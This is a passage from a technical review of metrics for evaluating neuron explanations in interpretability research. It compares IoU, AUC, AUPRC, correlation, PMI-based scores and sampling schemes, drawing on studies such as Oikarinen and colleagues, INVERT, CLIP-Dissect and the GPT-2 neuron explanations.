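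The remaining four scores in the study also failed in at least some cases. Two are versions of correlation and Spearman correlation computed on samples with too many strong activations. A third, based on mutual information, passed or failed depending on its settings. The fourth, a reversed AUPRC, failed only on simulated concepts that appear in half of all inputs.

F1 passes because it combines two scores that fail opposite tests. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried combining other pairs of scores. In the two settings where they tried it, the harmonic mean of the two balanced accuracies fell for at least 90% of units in both tests. Combining activation coverage with reversed AUC didn't help, because both favour general labels.

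Some of the scores that fail these tests are still in use. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) evaluates labels by a neuron's mean activation on generated pictures of the label and by AUC, though it also reports correlation. *LINE* (2026) states that it and similar labelling methods aim to maximise average activation and average rank. If a neuron for "dog" were labelled "poodle", the label would score well on all of these measures except correlation.

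### Where IoU only just works

Results were worse than average in the final layer of the scene classifier, where deleting marks lowered IoU and F1 for only 57% of units, and AUPRC for 84%. Oikarinen and colleagues say on the paper's project page that a passing score falls at least 90% of the time "in each setting", but only correlation and cosine similarity did so in all eight settings.

The likely cause is a very tight activation threshold. Suppose a class has 100 pictures and the neuron counts as active on only five, all of them in the class. The IoU is 5/100 = 0.05. Deleting half the marks leaves 50, and two or three of the five active pictures keep theirs. The IoU falls to 2/53 = 0.04 if two do, or rises to 3/52 = 0.06 if three do.

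IoU would therefore fall for about 50% of such neurons, AUPRC for about 81% and activation coverage for about 97%. The measured figures were 57%, 84% and 96%, so the threshold probably left only a few active pictures per neuron. Averaged over many random deletions, IoU would fall, but only by about 0.002.

This weakness matters outside the test. When a concept is much larger than the active area, IoU nearly equals detection accuracy and hardly changes if the label loses half its meaning. Correlation avoided the problem in the test because it used raw activations instead of thresholded ones.

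The hidden layers also give IoU an advantage, because the "correct" labels there are the ones with the highest IoU. When marks were deleted, IoU fell for at least 99.8% of units in both hidden layers. Correlation did just as well without that advantage.

### What AUPRC measures

None of the earlier evaluations that Oikarinen and colleagues catalogued used AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. The calculation ranks inputs by how likely they are to carry the concept, then lowers a cutoff step by step from the top of the ranking. At each step, it treats the inputs above the cutoff as carrying the concept and computes detection accuracy and activation coverage. AUPRC is the average detection accuracy, weighted by how much activation coverage each step adds.

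With yes-or-no marks there are only two steps, and the formula becomes:

AUPRC = activation coverage × detection accuracy + (1 − activation coverage) × share of inputs where the neuron is active

The last term is small for a neuron that is rarely active, so AUPRC is close to the product of the two one-sided scores. It gives 0.65 for "dog", 0.07 for "outdoors" and 0.24 for "poodle". Like IoU, it is low if either one-sided score is low.

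Oikarinen and colleagues attribute AUPRC's success to its being designed for data in which one class is rare. Many researchers recommend it for that reason, but McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show that it isn't generally better than AUC for rare classes. Correcting the order of two misranked neighbouring inputs improves AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but improves AUPRC more near the top. They argue that the choice of score should depend on which errors matter for the task, not on rarity alone.

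Their formula also explains why the two scores behave differently here. Reversed AUC depends on the false positive rate, the share of silent inputs that carry the label. If a concept appears in 0.1% of inputs, doubling the number of labelled inputs raises this rate from zero to only about 0.1%. AUPRC divides this rate by the share of all inputs that carry the label, now 0.2%, so the same extra labels halve the score. We want this drop when choosing a neuron's label, because half of the inputs the label now covers have nothing to do with the neuron.

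### Why rare concepts cause most failures

The effect is easiest to see for an ideal neuron that is active exactly where its concept is present. Let *g* be the share of inputs with the concept. Every score below starts at 1. Removing half the concept labels creates errors on *g*/2 of all inputs, and doubling the labels creates errors on *g* of them. Accuracy falls by those amounts because it is measured over all inputs. The drop in IoU is the number of errors divided by the number of inputs where the neuron is active or the concept is labeled, so *g* cancels out.

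| Score | Change when half the marks are deleted | Change when the marks are doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −*g*/2 | −*g* |
| IoU | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| F1 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Activation coverage | −0.5 | 0 |
| Detection accuracy | 0 | −0.5 |
| Balanced accuracy, label predicts neuron | −0.25 | −*g* ÷ (2(1 − *g*)) |
| Balanced accuracy, neuron predicts label | −*g* ÷ (2(2 − *g*)) | −0.25 |

A single ImageNet class appears in about 0.1% of the images, so accuracy would fall from 1 to 0.9995 if half of its positive labels were removed, and to 0.999 if enough wrong ones were added to double their number. These drops are tiny for such large errors. For a concept in half of all inputs, the same tests would lower accuracy by 0.25 and 0.5, and accuracy would work well.

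Oikarinen and colleagues checked the formulas by simulating neurons with frequencies from 0.01% to 49.9%. For common concepts, all the scores changed both when labels were removed and when they were added, except activation coverage, detection accuracy, and a few special cases such as the sampled versions of Spearman correlation. As the concept became rarer, the changes in the failing scores approached zero.

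The real units show the same pattern. Each bird feature appears in at least 5% of the images, and accuracy fell for at least 87% of those units in each test. Accuracy fell for less than 2% of the GPT-2 neurons when marks were deleted and about 17% when marks were added. Accuracy and the other scores that fail this way are especially unsuited to sparse autoencoder features, which are designed to be active rarely.

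Accuracy's result for ImageNet also depends heavily on the cutoff for counting a fall. The formula predicts that accuracy falls by 0.001 when the marks double, which is exactly the cutoff. Accuracy passed for 99.9% of the final-layer units with a cutoff of 0.0001, 62% with 0.001, and 6% with 0.01. IoU's pass rate stayed above 97% at all three cutoffs. This supports the proposal by Oikarinen and colleagues that a score should fall by at least some fixed amount however rare the concept is. IoU and F1 meet that requirement for ideal neurons, but accuracy can't meet it with any cutoff.

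Accuracy's one advantage is that it needed the least data to get close to its true value in Yan and colleagues' simulations with five scores. But a score can be very stable because most inputs neither activate the neuron nor carry the label, and this also makes it miss bad labels.

Spearman correlation fails for a related reason. It ranks all activations by size, and for a rare concept nearly all of them are close to zero. The order of those tiny values then affects the score far more than the gap between the neuron's low and high activations.

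### Checking against real categories

Errors in real labels aren't random. If a neuron detects tabby cats, someone may label it "cat", but probably not "tabby cats and some unrelated pieces of furniture". The neuron may also respond a little to other cats, so "cat" describes it better than a label with randomly added examples would.

Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on ImageNet using WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. For 1,000 neurons that each represent a class, they replaced the class with the smallest category that contains it. For 400 neurons that represent broader categories, they replaced the category with its largest subclass.

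| Score | Random marks removed | Real subclass | Random marks added | Real superclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |
| IoU | 96.8% | 91.6% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Activation coverage | 96.3% | 92.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Detection accuracy | 44.2% | 43.7% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 44.7% | 31.3% | 46.1% | 71.4% |
| Reversed AUC | 99.2% | 97.1% | 17.5% | 52.1% |

The paper calls the results "essentially identical". That is true of the scores that pass and of the two one-sided scores. Accuracy and reversed AUC detected real superclasses much more often than random ones, probably because many real superclasses more than double the number of marks. Both still fell well short of 90%, so random damage is a reasonable substitute for real superclasses when deciding which scores to reject.

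### Ranking labels for neurons of known meaning

A score that drops when a correct label is damaged might still be higher for a completely different label. Oikarinen and colleagues tested for this on neurons whose meaning is known, mostly the output neurons of classifiers and language models. They scored every combination of neuron and label in ten settings, more than a million pairs in total, and measured how well ranking the pairs by score separated the correct ones from the wrong ones.

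The measure of separation is again AUPRC, this time applied to the list of pairs. It is 1 if every correct pair ranks above every wrong pair, and close to 0 for random guessing. The table also gives the results for one vision transformer, with and without 400 broader categories among the neurons and labels:

| Score | Average over ten settings | ImageNet classes only | Classes and broader categories |
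|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| IoU and F1 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Detection accuracy | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AUC | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Activation coverage | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

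The last two columns are more informative than the average. ImageNet classes are all about the same size and don't overlap, so a bias toward large or small concepts barely affects a score, and even activation coverage is almost perfect. When the list includes broader categories, activation coverage drops to 0.08, because a label like "animal" covers every picture that activates a dog neuron. The mean activation difference has the opposite problem. It doesn't penalize labels that are too narrow, because a neuron for dogs in general is just as active on any one breed.

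An evaluation that uses only labels of similar size can therefore make a badly biased score look excellent. *CoSy* (Kopf and colleagues, 2024), which scores labels using AUC and the mean activation difference, includes a check of this easier kind. For 50 output neurons, the true labels got high scores and randomly chosen labels got low ones. This shows that the scores can detect an unrelated label, but not that they can detect one that is too specific.

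Correlation came first on average, but AUPRC beat it in all three image settings where the concept marks came from SigLIP, a model that relates images to text. With the broader categories included, AUPRC scored 0.75 there and correlation scored 0.70. The source of the marks can matter even more for combined scores. For example, the harmonic mean of activation coverage and AUC was 0.89 in the same setting with human marks but 0.01 with SigLIP's.

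Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on this ranking, because output neurons may differ from hidden ones. Training pushes an output neuron to match one class, while a hidden neuron may respond to several unrelated things or to something without a name. Performance was already much lower for detectors of bird features trained as weighted sums of an image model's outputs, where correlation reached only 0.47 and IoU 0.28.

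### A constant that breaks cosine similarity

Cosine similarity passes both tests and comes second in the ranking, but it has a serious flaw because adding a constant to every activation can change its result. Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of the bird-concept neurons in a concept bottleneck model. This doesn't change which inputs activate a neuron more than others, and the next layer could cancel it by adjusting its own constants. Yet the ranking result for cosine similarity fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while all the other scores stayed the same.

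Unlike correlation, cosine similarity doesn't subtract the averages first. So if every activation is well above zero, every input with the label counts as a partial match, even when the neuron isn't responding to it.

In the photograph example, adding 1 to every activation makes it 2 on the 50 active photographs and 1 on the others. The cosine similarity for "dog" drops from 0.80 to 0.38, while the similarity for "outdoors" rises from 0.26 to 0.78. As the added constant grows, the score approaches the square root of the concept's frequency, so the most common concept eventually scores highest.

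Cosine similarity is therefore safe only if the neuron's resting activation is close to zero. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend correlation instead.

### When random marks raise IoU

Passing both tests is necessary for a reliable score but not sufficient, as cosine similarity shows. The tests also compare a good label only with damaged copies of itself. They don't test a large unrelated concept on a neuron that no label fits well. IoU can pass both tests and still return default labels such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey" for weak activations.

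Oikarinen and colleagues derive the condition under which this happens, although they don't connect it to default labels. Adding marks at random raises IoU if:

neuron only ÷ neither > IoU

This is the general rule for added concepts, applied to marks unrelated to the neuron. For "dog", the left side is 10/940, or about 0.01, and the IoU is 0.67, so random marks lower the score. In the hidden-layer tests, only the top 0.5% of activations counted as active, so the tests never came close to meeting the condition.

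For weak activations, however, IoU can fail the extra-labels test. In the weakest band of the ResNet18 studied by La Rosa and colleagues, the labels' average IoU was only 0.27. If that band covers a third of all pixels, the labels' average scores make the left side about 0.48, so random marks would raise the IoU.

Correlation doesn't have this problem. Random marks fall on strong and weak activations alike, so they add nothing to the link between neuron and label but make the label more common. If *p* is the share of inputs with the label, and *p* is below one half, the average effects in a large dataset are:

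correlation after deleting half the marks = old correlation × √((1 − *p*) ÷ (2 − *p*))

correlation after doubling the marks = old correlation × √((1 − 2*p*) ÷ (2 − 2*p*))

Both factors are always below 1, and are about 0.71 for a rare concept. Any positive correlation therefore shrinks, no matter how weakly the label fits or how often the neuron is active. This is a better reason to prefer correlation than its slightly higher pass rate.

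A score that drops when extra marks are added also drops when annotators add them by mistake. Suppose a neuron perfectly matches a concept that appears in 0.1% of pictures, but annotators also mark 1% of the other pictures by mistake. Wrong marks then outnumber right ones by ten to one, the IoU drops from 1 to 0.09, and the correlation drops from 1 to 0.30. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan et al., 2025) uses correlation for a study with human raters because it passes both tests, and reports an error rate of about 13% per rating. The study had to combine several ratings per picture to keep such errors from outnumbering the correct marks for rare concepts. Rating a whole dataset three times would also have cost about $600 for a single neuron-label pair. Activation coverage is much cheaper, but it can't reveal that a label is too general, however many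 ratings of active inputs are collected.

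## Correcting scores for common concepts

Activation coverage favours labels that fit almost everything. An obvious repair is to lower a label's score by an amount that depends on how common the label is. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) does this with logarithms:

PMI = log P(label | active) − log P(label)

P(label | active) is activation coverage, and P(label) is the concept frequency. A label that is equally common among active inputs and in the whole dataset scores zero. Researchers often multiply the penalty by a weight *w*:

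score = log P(label | active) − *w* × log P(label)

In the photograph example, "outdoors" fits 90% of the photographs that activate the neuron and 60% of all photographs. The figures are 80% and 5% for "dog", and 20% and 1% for "poodle". With natural logarithms, the scores are:

| Weight *w* | dog | outdoors | poodle | Best label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.11 | −1.61 | outdoors |
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 0.15 | 0.69 | dog |
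| 1 | 2.77 | 0.41 | 3.00 | poodle |

The best label changes from "outdoors" to "dog" at a weight of about 0.05, and from "dog" to "poodle" at about 0.86. Rewriting the score in terms of the two one-sided scores explains why:

score = (1 − *w*) × log(activation coverage) + *w* × log(detection accuracy) + a constant

The constant is the same for every label of a given neuron, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Raising the weight therefore shifts the score from activation coverage toward detection accuracy, which favors rare concepts. At a weight of 0.5, the score ranks labels exactly as cosine similarity does on yes-or-no data.

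For a neuron that fires at random, the most common concept still has the highest average score at any penalty weight below 1. At a weight of 1, the score ranks labels by detection accuracy alone, which biases a search toward rare concepts that score well by chance.

### Penalising common descriptions

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues used this score to choose descriptions in ordinary English in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). Their method, MILAN, represents each neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions highlighted. They trained an image-captioning model to estimate P(label | active), using about 60,000 human descriptions of such image sets from 20,000 units in seven networks. They trained a language model on the text of the same descriptions to estimate P(label).

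P(label) is therefore the probability that a person would use the description for any neuron, which can differ from how often the concept appears in the images. If nearly every image showed the outdoors but annotators rarely mentioned it, "outdoors" would get almost no penalty for being common.

MILAN gives the penalty a weight of only 0.2. With the full penalty, the descriptions became ungrammatical, because the penalty also discouraged common words like "the". The captioning model first proposes 50 likely descriptions, and the weighted score then reranks them, so the penalty can't produce a description that isn't among those 50.

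Hernandez and colleagues tested the method on four networks whose neurons they had left out of the training data. They compared its descriptions with human ones using BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. The penalty raised the score for all four networks by 0.01 to 0.08, and the resulting scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.38. But the annotators had seen only regions where the neuron was highly active, so the test can't show whether a description also fits many regions where the neuron is inactive, which is the error the penalty is meant to prevent.

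MILAN's descriptions can still be too general. For one unit that people described as "sea life", it produced "Similar color patterns". *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) found that MILAN's descriptions were often too generic, such as "vehicles" for a unit that responds to buses.

### Concept scores without annotation

CLIP-Dissect labels neurons without using human descriptions of them or marked images. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. CLIP's training pushes the embedding of an image towards that of its caption. Multiplying an image's embedding by a text's embedding entry by entry and adding up the products gives a score for how well the text matches the image.

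Oikarinen and Weng compute this score for every probing image and each of 20,000 common English words. For each image, they convert the scores into probabilities that add up to one across the words. They then look for the word that best matches the images that activate the neuron most.

This can work even when the concept is missing from the probing dataset. CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, has no pictures of dogs or birds, but CLIP-Dissect used it to find the right breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed neurons and the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. A bird neuron may respond weakly to a dolphin, and CLIP's scores can reflect the same slight resemblance. IoU would be zero for every dog breed and bird species because none appears in the data.

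To score a word, Oikarinen and Weng multiply its probabilities over the images that most activate the neuron. They use this product in place of P(label | active), and its average over all neurons in the layer in place of P(label). One version uses 28 images and a weight of 0.6, and the other, SoftWPMI, uses 100 images and a weight of 1. SoftWPMI gives each image a probability of belonging to the neuron's set, so one image without the concept lowers the product sharply but can't reduce it to zero.

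With a weight of 1, the formula simplifies to:

score = log(number of neurons) + log(word's product for this neuron ÷ sum of its products for all neurons)

The first term is the same for every word, so the best word is the one for which this neuron has the largest *share* of the layer's total. Suppose ten neurons fit "dog" equally well, so each has a share of one tenth. If one of them also fits "poodle", but a thousand times less well than "dog", and no other neuron fits "poodle" at all, its share for "poodle" is 100% and "poodle" becomes its label. This helps tell neurons apart, but it can misdescribe what each one responds to.

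Oikarinen and Weng tested the scores on the output neurons of a ResNet-50, with the 1,000 ImageNet class names as candidates and ImageNet validation images as probing data. SoftWPMI found the correct class for 95.0% of the neurons, the 28-image version for 87.0%, and cosine similarity for 15.9%. These neurons suit a score that rewards uniqueness, because each class belongs to exactly one of them. Oikarinen and Weng had also tuned the 28-image version on neurons of this kind. Hidden neurons are harder to label. In a check of 500 chosen at random, the labels were a good match for 65.5% on average.

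Frequency causes a similar problem for words in language models. One way to label a feature by its effect on the output is to list the words whose embeddings match the feature best. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that this can fail for frequent words because their embeddings are often unusually long, which inflates the match. In a correction the survey describes, Wu and colleagues (2025) choose the set of words that has the highest mutual information with the feature, so a word must also be specific to that feature.

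### Ranking images by activation

INVERT, the method Bykov and colleagues introduce in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, avoids the frequency problem without a penalty. It averages each activation map into one number per image and ranks concepts by AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen image without it.

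AUC doesn't depend on how common the concept is. Adding a second copy of every dog photograph doubles both the number of pairs and the number of pairs in which the dog photograph activates the neuron more than the other photograph, so the score for "dog" stays the same. A neuron that fires at random has an expected AUC of 0.5 for every concept, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1 for its concept.

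When activations are yes-or-no and ties count as half, AUC equals the version of balanced accuracy in which the neuron predicts the label. AUC is 0.89 for "dog", 0.53 for "outdoors" and 0.98 for "poodle", so choosing the label with the highest AUC avoids "outdoors" but picks "poodle" over "dog".

AUC can also be tested for significance, because it is equivalent to the Mann–Whitney statistic, which is used to test whether values in one group tend to be higher than values in another. The test's *p*-value is the probability of getting an AUC at least as far from 0.5 as the one observed if the neuron and the concept were unrelated. For one neuron in a vision transformer, a poor label had a *p*-value of 0.35, while INVERT's labels all had *p*-values below 0.005.

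The test is too lenient for a label that comes from a search. Bykov and colleagues use the standard cutoff of 0.05 and search 1,000 ImageNet classes and 473 broader categories. Even if none of these were related to the neuron, about 74 would be expected to pass by chance. With enough images, a concept can also pass with an AUC only slightly above 0.5, so a significant label may still describe the neuron badly.

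To prevent very narrow labels, INVERT lets the user set a minimum and maximum share of images that a label may cover. Bykov and colleagues show what happens to the label of one ResNet18 neuron as the minimum rises:

| Label | Share of images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.96 |
| recreational vehicle OR truck AND NOT pickup | 0.7% | 0.92 |
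| public transport OR motor vehicle AND NOT car | 1.6% | 0.82 |

They call this a trade-off between simplicity and precision. AUC can't be used to decide which of these labels is best, because here it always gives the highest score to the narrowest one. By setting the minimum, the user in effect decides how broad the label will be.

### AUC and IoU choose different labels

Bykov and colleagues compared INVERT with Network Dissection on neurons whose correct label is known. In three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT identified 73% to 87% of the output neurons correctly, while Network Dissection identified 19% to 20%. The results were much closer in two models that locate objects in images. INVERT scored 98.8% and Network Dissection 95.1% in one model, and both scored 95.2% in the other.

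The large gap on ImageNet probably has more to do with the data than with IoU. A classifier's output neuron produces a single number per image, so its mask must cover the whole image or none of it. Bykov and colleagues compared these masks with concept masks made from the boxes around objects. IoU did well on the models that locate objects, which produce spatial maps.

In hidden layers, the two scores often disagree. For networks trained on scenes, Bykov and colleagues chose a single-concept label for each neuron by one score and then computed both scores for it:

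| Layer of ResNet18 | Score used to choose labels | Mean AUC | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | AUC | 0.90 | 0.006 |
| Layer 4 | IoU | 0.84 | 0.058 |
| Layer 3 | AUC | 0.88 | 0.001 |
| Layer 3 | IoU | 0.55 | 0.012 |

In layer 3, the labels with the highest IoU have an AUC barely above the chance level of 0.5, so the presence of the labelled concept in an image hardly predicts the neuron's average activation on that image. This supports the concern that a low IoU can arise by chance.

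The scores also measure different behaviour. IoU uses only the strongest activations at individual positions, while INVERT uses the average over the whole map. One layer-3 neuron got the label "car" from IoU and "ocean" from AUC, although "ocean" had an IoU of zero. Bykov and colleagues treat this as evidence against IoU because ocean pictures were among the most activating images. But they ranked the images by average activation, which can be high if a neuron responds weakly across the whole picture. The neuron's strongest local responses may still occur on cars.

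Longer labels reveal a more serious problem with AUC. When Bykov and colleagues allowed labels to combine two concepts, the mean AUC rose from about 0.9 to above 0.995 in all four layers they tested, while IoU stayed below 0.005. Joining two rare concepts with OR gives roughly a weighted average of their AUCs, so OR can't explain the increase. AND is the likely cause, because it can narrow a label to a handful of images that happen to activate the neuron strongly. AND has less effect with ImageNet's labels, since each image has only one class.

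### Incomplete marks and narrow labels

AUC's bias toward narrow labels is also its main practical advantage, because it makes the score less sensitive to missing marks. Suppose annotators missed half of the dogs in the photograph example. The AUC for "dog" would fall only from 0.89 to about 0.88, while IoU would nearly halve. AUC would change so little because the 25 photographs with unmarked dogs would be a small part of the 975 counted as having no dog.

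This tolerance is useful when researchers compare generated images of a concept with ordinary images, since some of the ordinary ones also contain it. Oikarinen and colleagues note that AUC suits such incompletely marked data, but warn against relying on it alone.

Incomplete marks and a narrow label can produce exactly the same data. A list that marks only half of the dogs could be an unfinished annotation of "dog" or a complete annotation of some narrower concept. No score computed from the activations and marks alone can penalise a narrow label without also penalising incomplete marks. Researchers therefore have to decide how far to trust the marks. If the marks are reasonably complete, correlation is a better choice. If only the positive examples are reliable, AUC is reasonable, but researchers should also report activation coverage on a separately annotated sample, which would show that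 a label like "poodle" is too narrow.

*CoSy* includes an overview showing that labelling methods optimise different scores. Comparing them all by one score therefore favours the methods that optimise it.

### Comparing with similar images

Correcting for frequency doesn't help much when two concepts usually appear together. A neuron that responds to spider webs will fire on many pictures with spiders. "Spider" is rare in most datasets, so a penalty on common labels barely affects its score. Pictures of spiders without webs would be more useful for telling the two labels apart.

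An earlier method, FALCON, listed concepts for images that strongly activate a neuron and for similar images that activate it weakly, then removed any concept that appeared in both lists. Bouanani and colleagues, in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, point out that this is too crude for a concept that is only partly relevant. Only about 20% of individual neurons were explainable by FALCON's criteria, so the method was applied to groups of neurons instead.

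Bouanani and colleagues work with single neurons. For each of the 30 images that activate a neuron most, they find the most similar image, according to CLIP, among those that activate it less than average. They then subtract the shared part of the two embeddings:

adjusted embedding = active image − γ × (similarity of the two images) × contrasting image

γ sets how much of the shared direction to subtract, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. The method then adds up the 30 adjusted embeddings, giving more weight to stronger activations, and chooses the label whose text embedding best matches the sum. For the spider-web neuron, older methods returned "spider" or "garden spider", while this one returned "spider web".

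They tested the method on 200 units from each of four models and gave every method the same list of candidate labels. The first column below is the mean activation on generated images of the label, as a percentage of the neuron's highest activation in the probing data. The last column is the correlation between the neuron's activations and another model's estimates of how well the label fits real images. SemanticLens is the method that Bouanani and colleagues extended.

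| Method | Activation on generated images | AUC on generated images | Correlation on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | 36% | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 38% | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| Weighted sums of concepts | 37% | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| Contrastive projection, γ = 1 | 41% | 0.87 | 0.24 |

The contrastive method leads most clearly in the first column. But mean activation and AUC don't penalise narrow labels, so a method that makes labels more specific can gain on both even when the broader label was right. Correlation does penalise narrow labels, and on that metric the contrastive method beats SemanticLens by only about 0.01, which is less than the standard errors. Weighted sums score highest on correlation partly because that method fits its labels to the whole range of activations.

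The evidence is better for using contrasting images earlier, when a model proposes the candidate labels. Bouanani and colleagues showed image-and-text models a grid of active images, either alone or beside a grid of contrasting ones. In one comparison covering 200 features, 390 of 600 proposed labels were distinct without the contrasting images, and 529 of 600 were distinct with them. The labels proposed with contrasting images were more specific and predicted real activations better, with the correlation rising significantly for all but one of the models and by over 18% in the best case.

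Subtraction can remove too much. For an elephant neuron, the contrasting images showed other animals in the same habitat. Subtracting what they shared with the elephant images also removed much of the meaning of "animal", and the label became "elephant tree", a kind of plant. Setting γ to 0.5 restored "African elephant".

The same problem was worse for close-up pictures of skin lesions, where the active and contrasting images had an average similarity of 0.96. At that similarity, full subtraction leaves only about 28% of an embedding's length, while a γ of 0.5 leaves about 56%. The test covered only 64 neurons. With the basic list of diagnoses, full subtraction had a correlation of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for SemanticLens and 0.21 for CLIP-Dissect. After the researchers added labels proposed using contrasting images, a γ of 0.5 gave the best result, 0.25.

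Contrasting images can also remove the correct concept and favour a narrower one when the neuron misses a few examples. The "dog" neuron in the photograph example misses ten dogs, none of them poodles. Those ten photographs are probably the inactive images most similar to the dogs that activate it, so the method would subtract "dog" and favour "poodle".

### Random baselines

Another correction compares a label's score with the score expected by chance. Bykov and colleagues did this using randomly chosen wrong labels for the output neurons of an object detector. The correct labels had a mean IoU of 0.84, and the random ones had a mean of 0.008. For AUC, the means were 0.96 and 0.50. The chance level of AUC is always 0.50, but the chance level of IoU must be calculated for each neuron and concept.

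Subtracting the IoU expected by chance can change which results look impressive. In La Rosa and colleagues' five-band experiment, labels for the weakest activations had a mean IoU of 0.27, compared with 0.05 for single concepts on the top 0.5% of activations. If the weakest band covers a third of the pixels and its label covers half, chance alone gives an IoU of 0.25, leaving only 0.02. For the top 0.5%, chance gives at most 0.005, leaving at least 0.045.

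Comparing a label that won a search with one random label is still too lenient. A stricter baseline would shuffle the neuron's activations among the images, run the whole search again, and record the best score. Repeating this many times would show how high the best score gets by chance. This baseline would account for both how common the concepts are and how many candidates were searched.

For pixel scores, the shuffling should keep each activation map intact, because neighbouring pixels tend to be active together. Untrained networks, like those to which La Rosa and colleagues assigned default labels, offer another baseline. Their activations still depend on simple image properties such as brightness, a dependence that shuffling would remove.

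A shuffled search would be especially useful for AUC. If a concept appears in only one image of a large dataset, its AUC for a shuffled neuron is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With 100 such concepts, each in a different image, the best AUC would exceed 0.99 in about 63% of shuffles.

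## Scoring on selected or generated inputs

To compute a correlation or an IoU, an evaluator needs to know whether the label applies to every input. Judgements by people or large language models cost money, so most evaluators collect them for only a small selection of inputs. Errors outside that selection don't affect the score, so even a good formula can give a misleading result.

### Only the strongest activations

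The easiest way to select inputs is to take the few images that activate a neuron most. Raters then judge whether the label fits these images. This measures only activation coverage, so it can't detect a label that is too broad.

A selection this small can also hide the fact that a label is too narrow. Suppose, as before, that a neuron outputs 10 on each of ten poodles and 2 on each of another 40 photographs, most of them showing other dogs. Raters who judged all 50 active photographs would give "poodle" an activation coverage of 0.20. Raters who judged only the top ten, all poodles, would give it 1.00. They would also give "dog" 1.00, so their answers couldn't show which label is better.

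### Adding random inputs

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. It scored the labels by simulation. A language model predicted the neuron's activation on each token from the label, and the score was based on the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The scoring used a wider selection of text, with ten excerpts per neuron, five containing its highest activations and five chosen at random.

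The random excerpts should expose labels that are too broad, but Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, show why they rarely do. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about every "2001", but this lowers the score only if "2001" appears in one of the excerpts. If a share *n* of all excerpts contains it, the chance that at least one of the five random ones does is:

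1 − (1 − *n*)⁵ ≈ 5*n*

If "2001" appears in one excerpt in 1,000, the error goes unnoticed about 99.5% of the time. Extremely broad labels are easier to detect because the score compares individual tokens. A label like "any word" would predict activity throughout the top excerpts, but the neuron is inactive on most of their tokens.

Oikarinen and colleagues included this kind of selection in their tests of adding and removing marks, using 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. When they doubled the marks, correlation fell for only 60% of units, compared with 99.9% when they used all inputs. Tripling the marks hardly helped. In one image classifier, correlation fell for 48% of units, up from 45%.

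Their simulations of neurons that match a concept perfectly show how much this depends on rarity. The last column applies Huang and colleagues' formula to 25 random inputs:

| Share of inputs with the concept | Neurons whose correlation fell when marks doubled | Chance that a false mark is among 25 random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| 1% | 22.6% | 22.2% |
| 0.1% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
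| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The close agreement suggests that the score misses false marks simply because the sample rarely contains any. For a concept in 0.1% of inputs, an evaluator would need about 3,000 random inputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one false mark.

On neurons of known meaning, this selection also made correlation worse at ranking correct labels above wrong ones, and its average result fell from 0.88 to 0.66. Spearman correlation improved from 0.09 to 0.34 but was still one of the worst scores. It probably improved because the selection leaves out most of the near-zero activations whose order otherwise dominates the ranks.

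### Testing a label on the words it names

Huang and colleagues evaluated the highest-scoring GPT-2 labels. OpenAI, which published the work by Bills and colleagues, had reported over 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the neurons they considered, and took a random sample of 300.

They treated each label as a claim that the neuron fires on *all and only* the words and phrases the label names. To test "all", they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit the label, placed each in a sentence, and checked whether the neuron fired. To test "only", they searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether those fit the label. They also checked the test sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and removed the rest.

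The average detection accuracy was 0.64 and the average activation coverage was 0.50, giving an F1 of 0.56. So the neurons didn't activate on about a third of the examples that fit their labels, and half of what activated them didn't fit. A neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia. One labelled "color-related words" didn't activate on "magenta" but did in a sentence about opening a bakery.

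The labels were far better than chance, since randomly paired labels and neurons had an F1 of zero. But among these neurons, the original score did not predict label quality, as its correlation with F1 was −0.1. Part of the reason may be that all 300 labels had original scores between 0.8 and 1, so the scores varied little.

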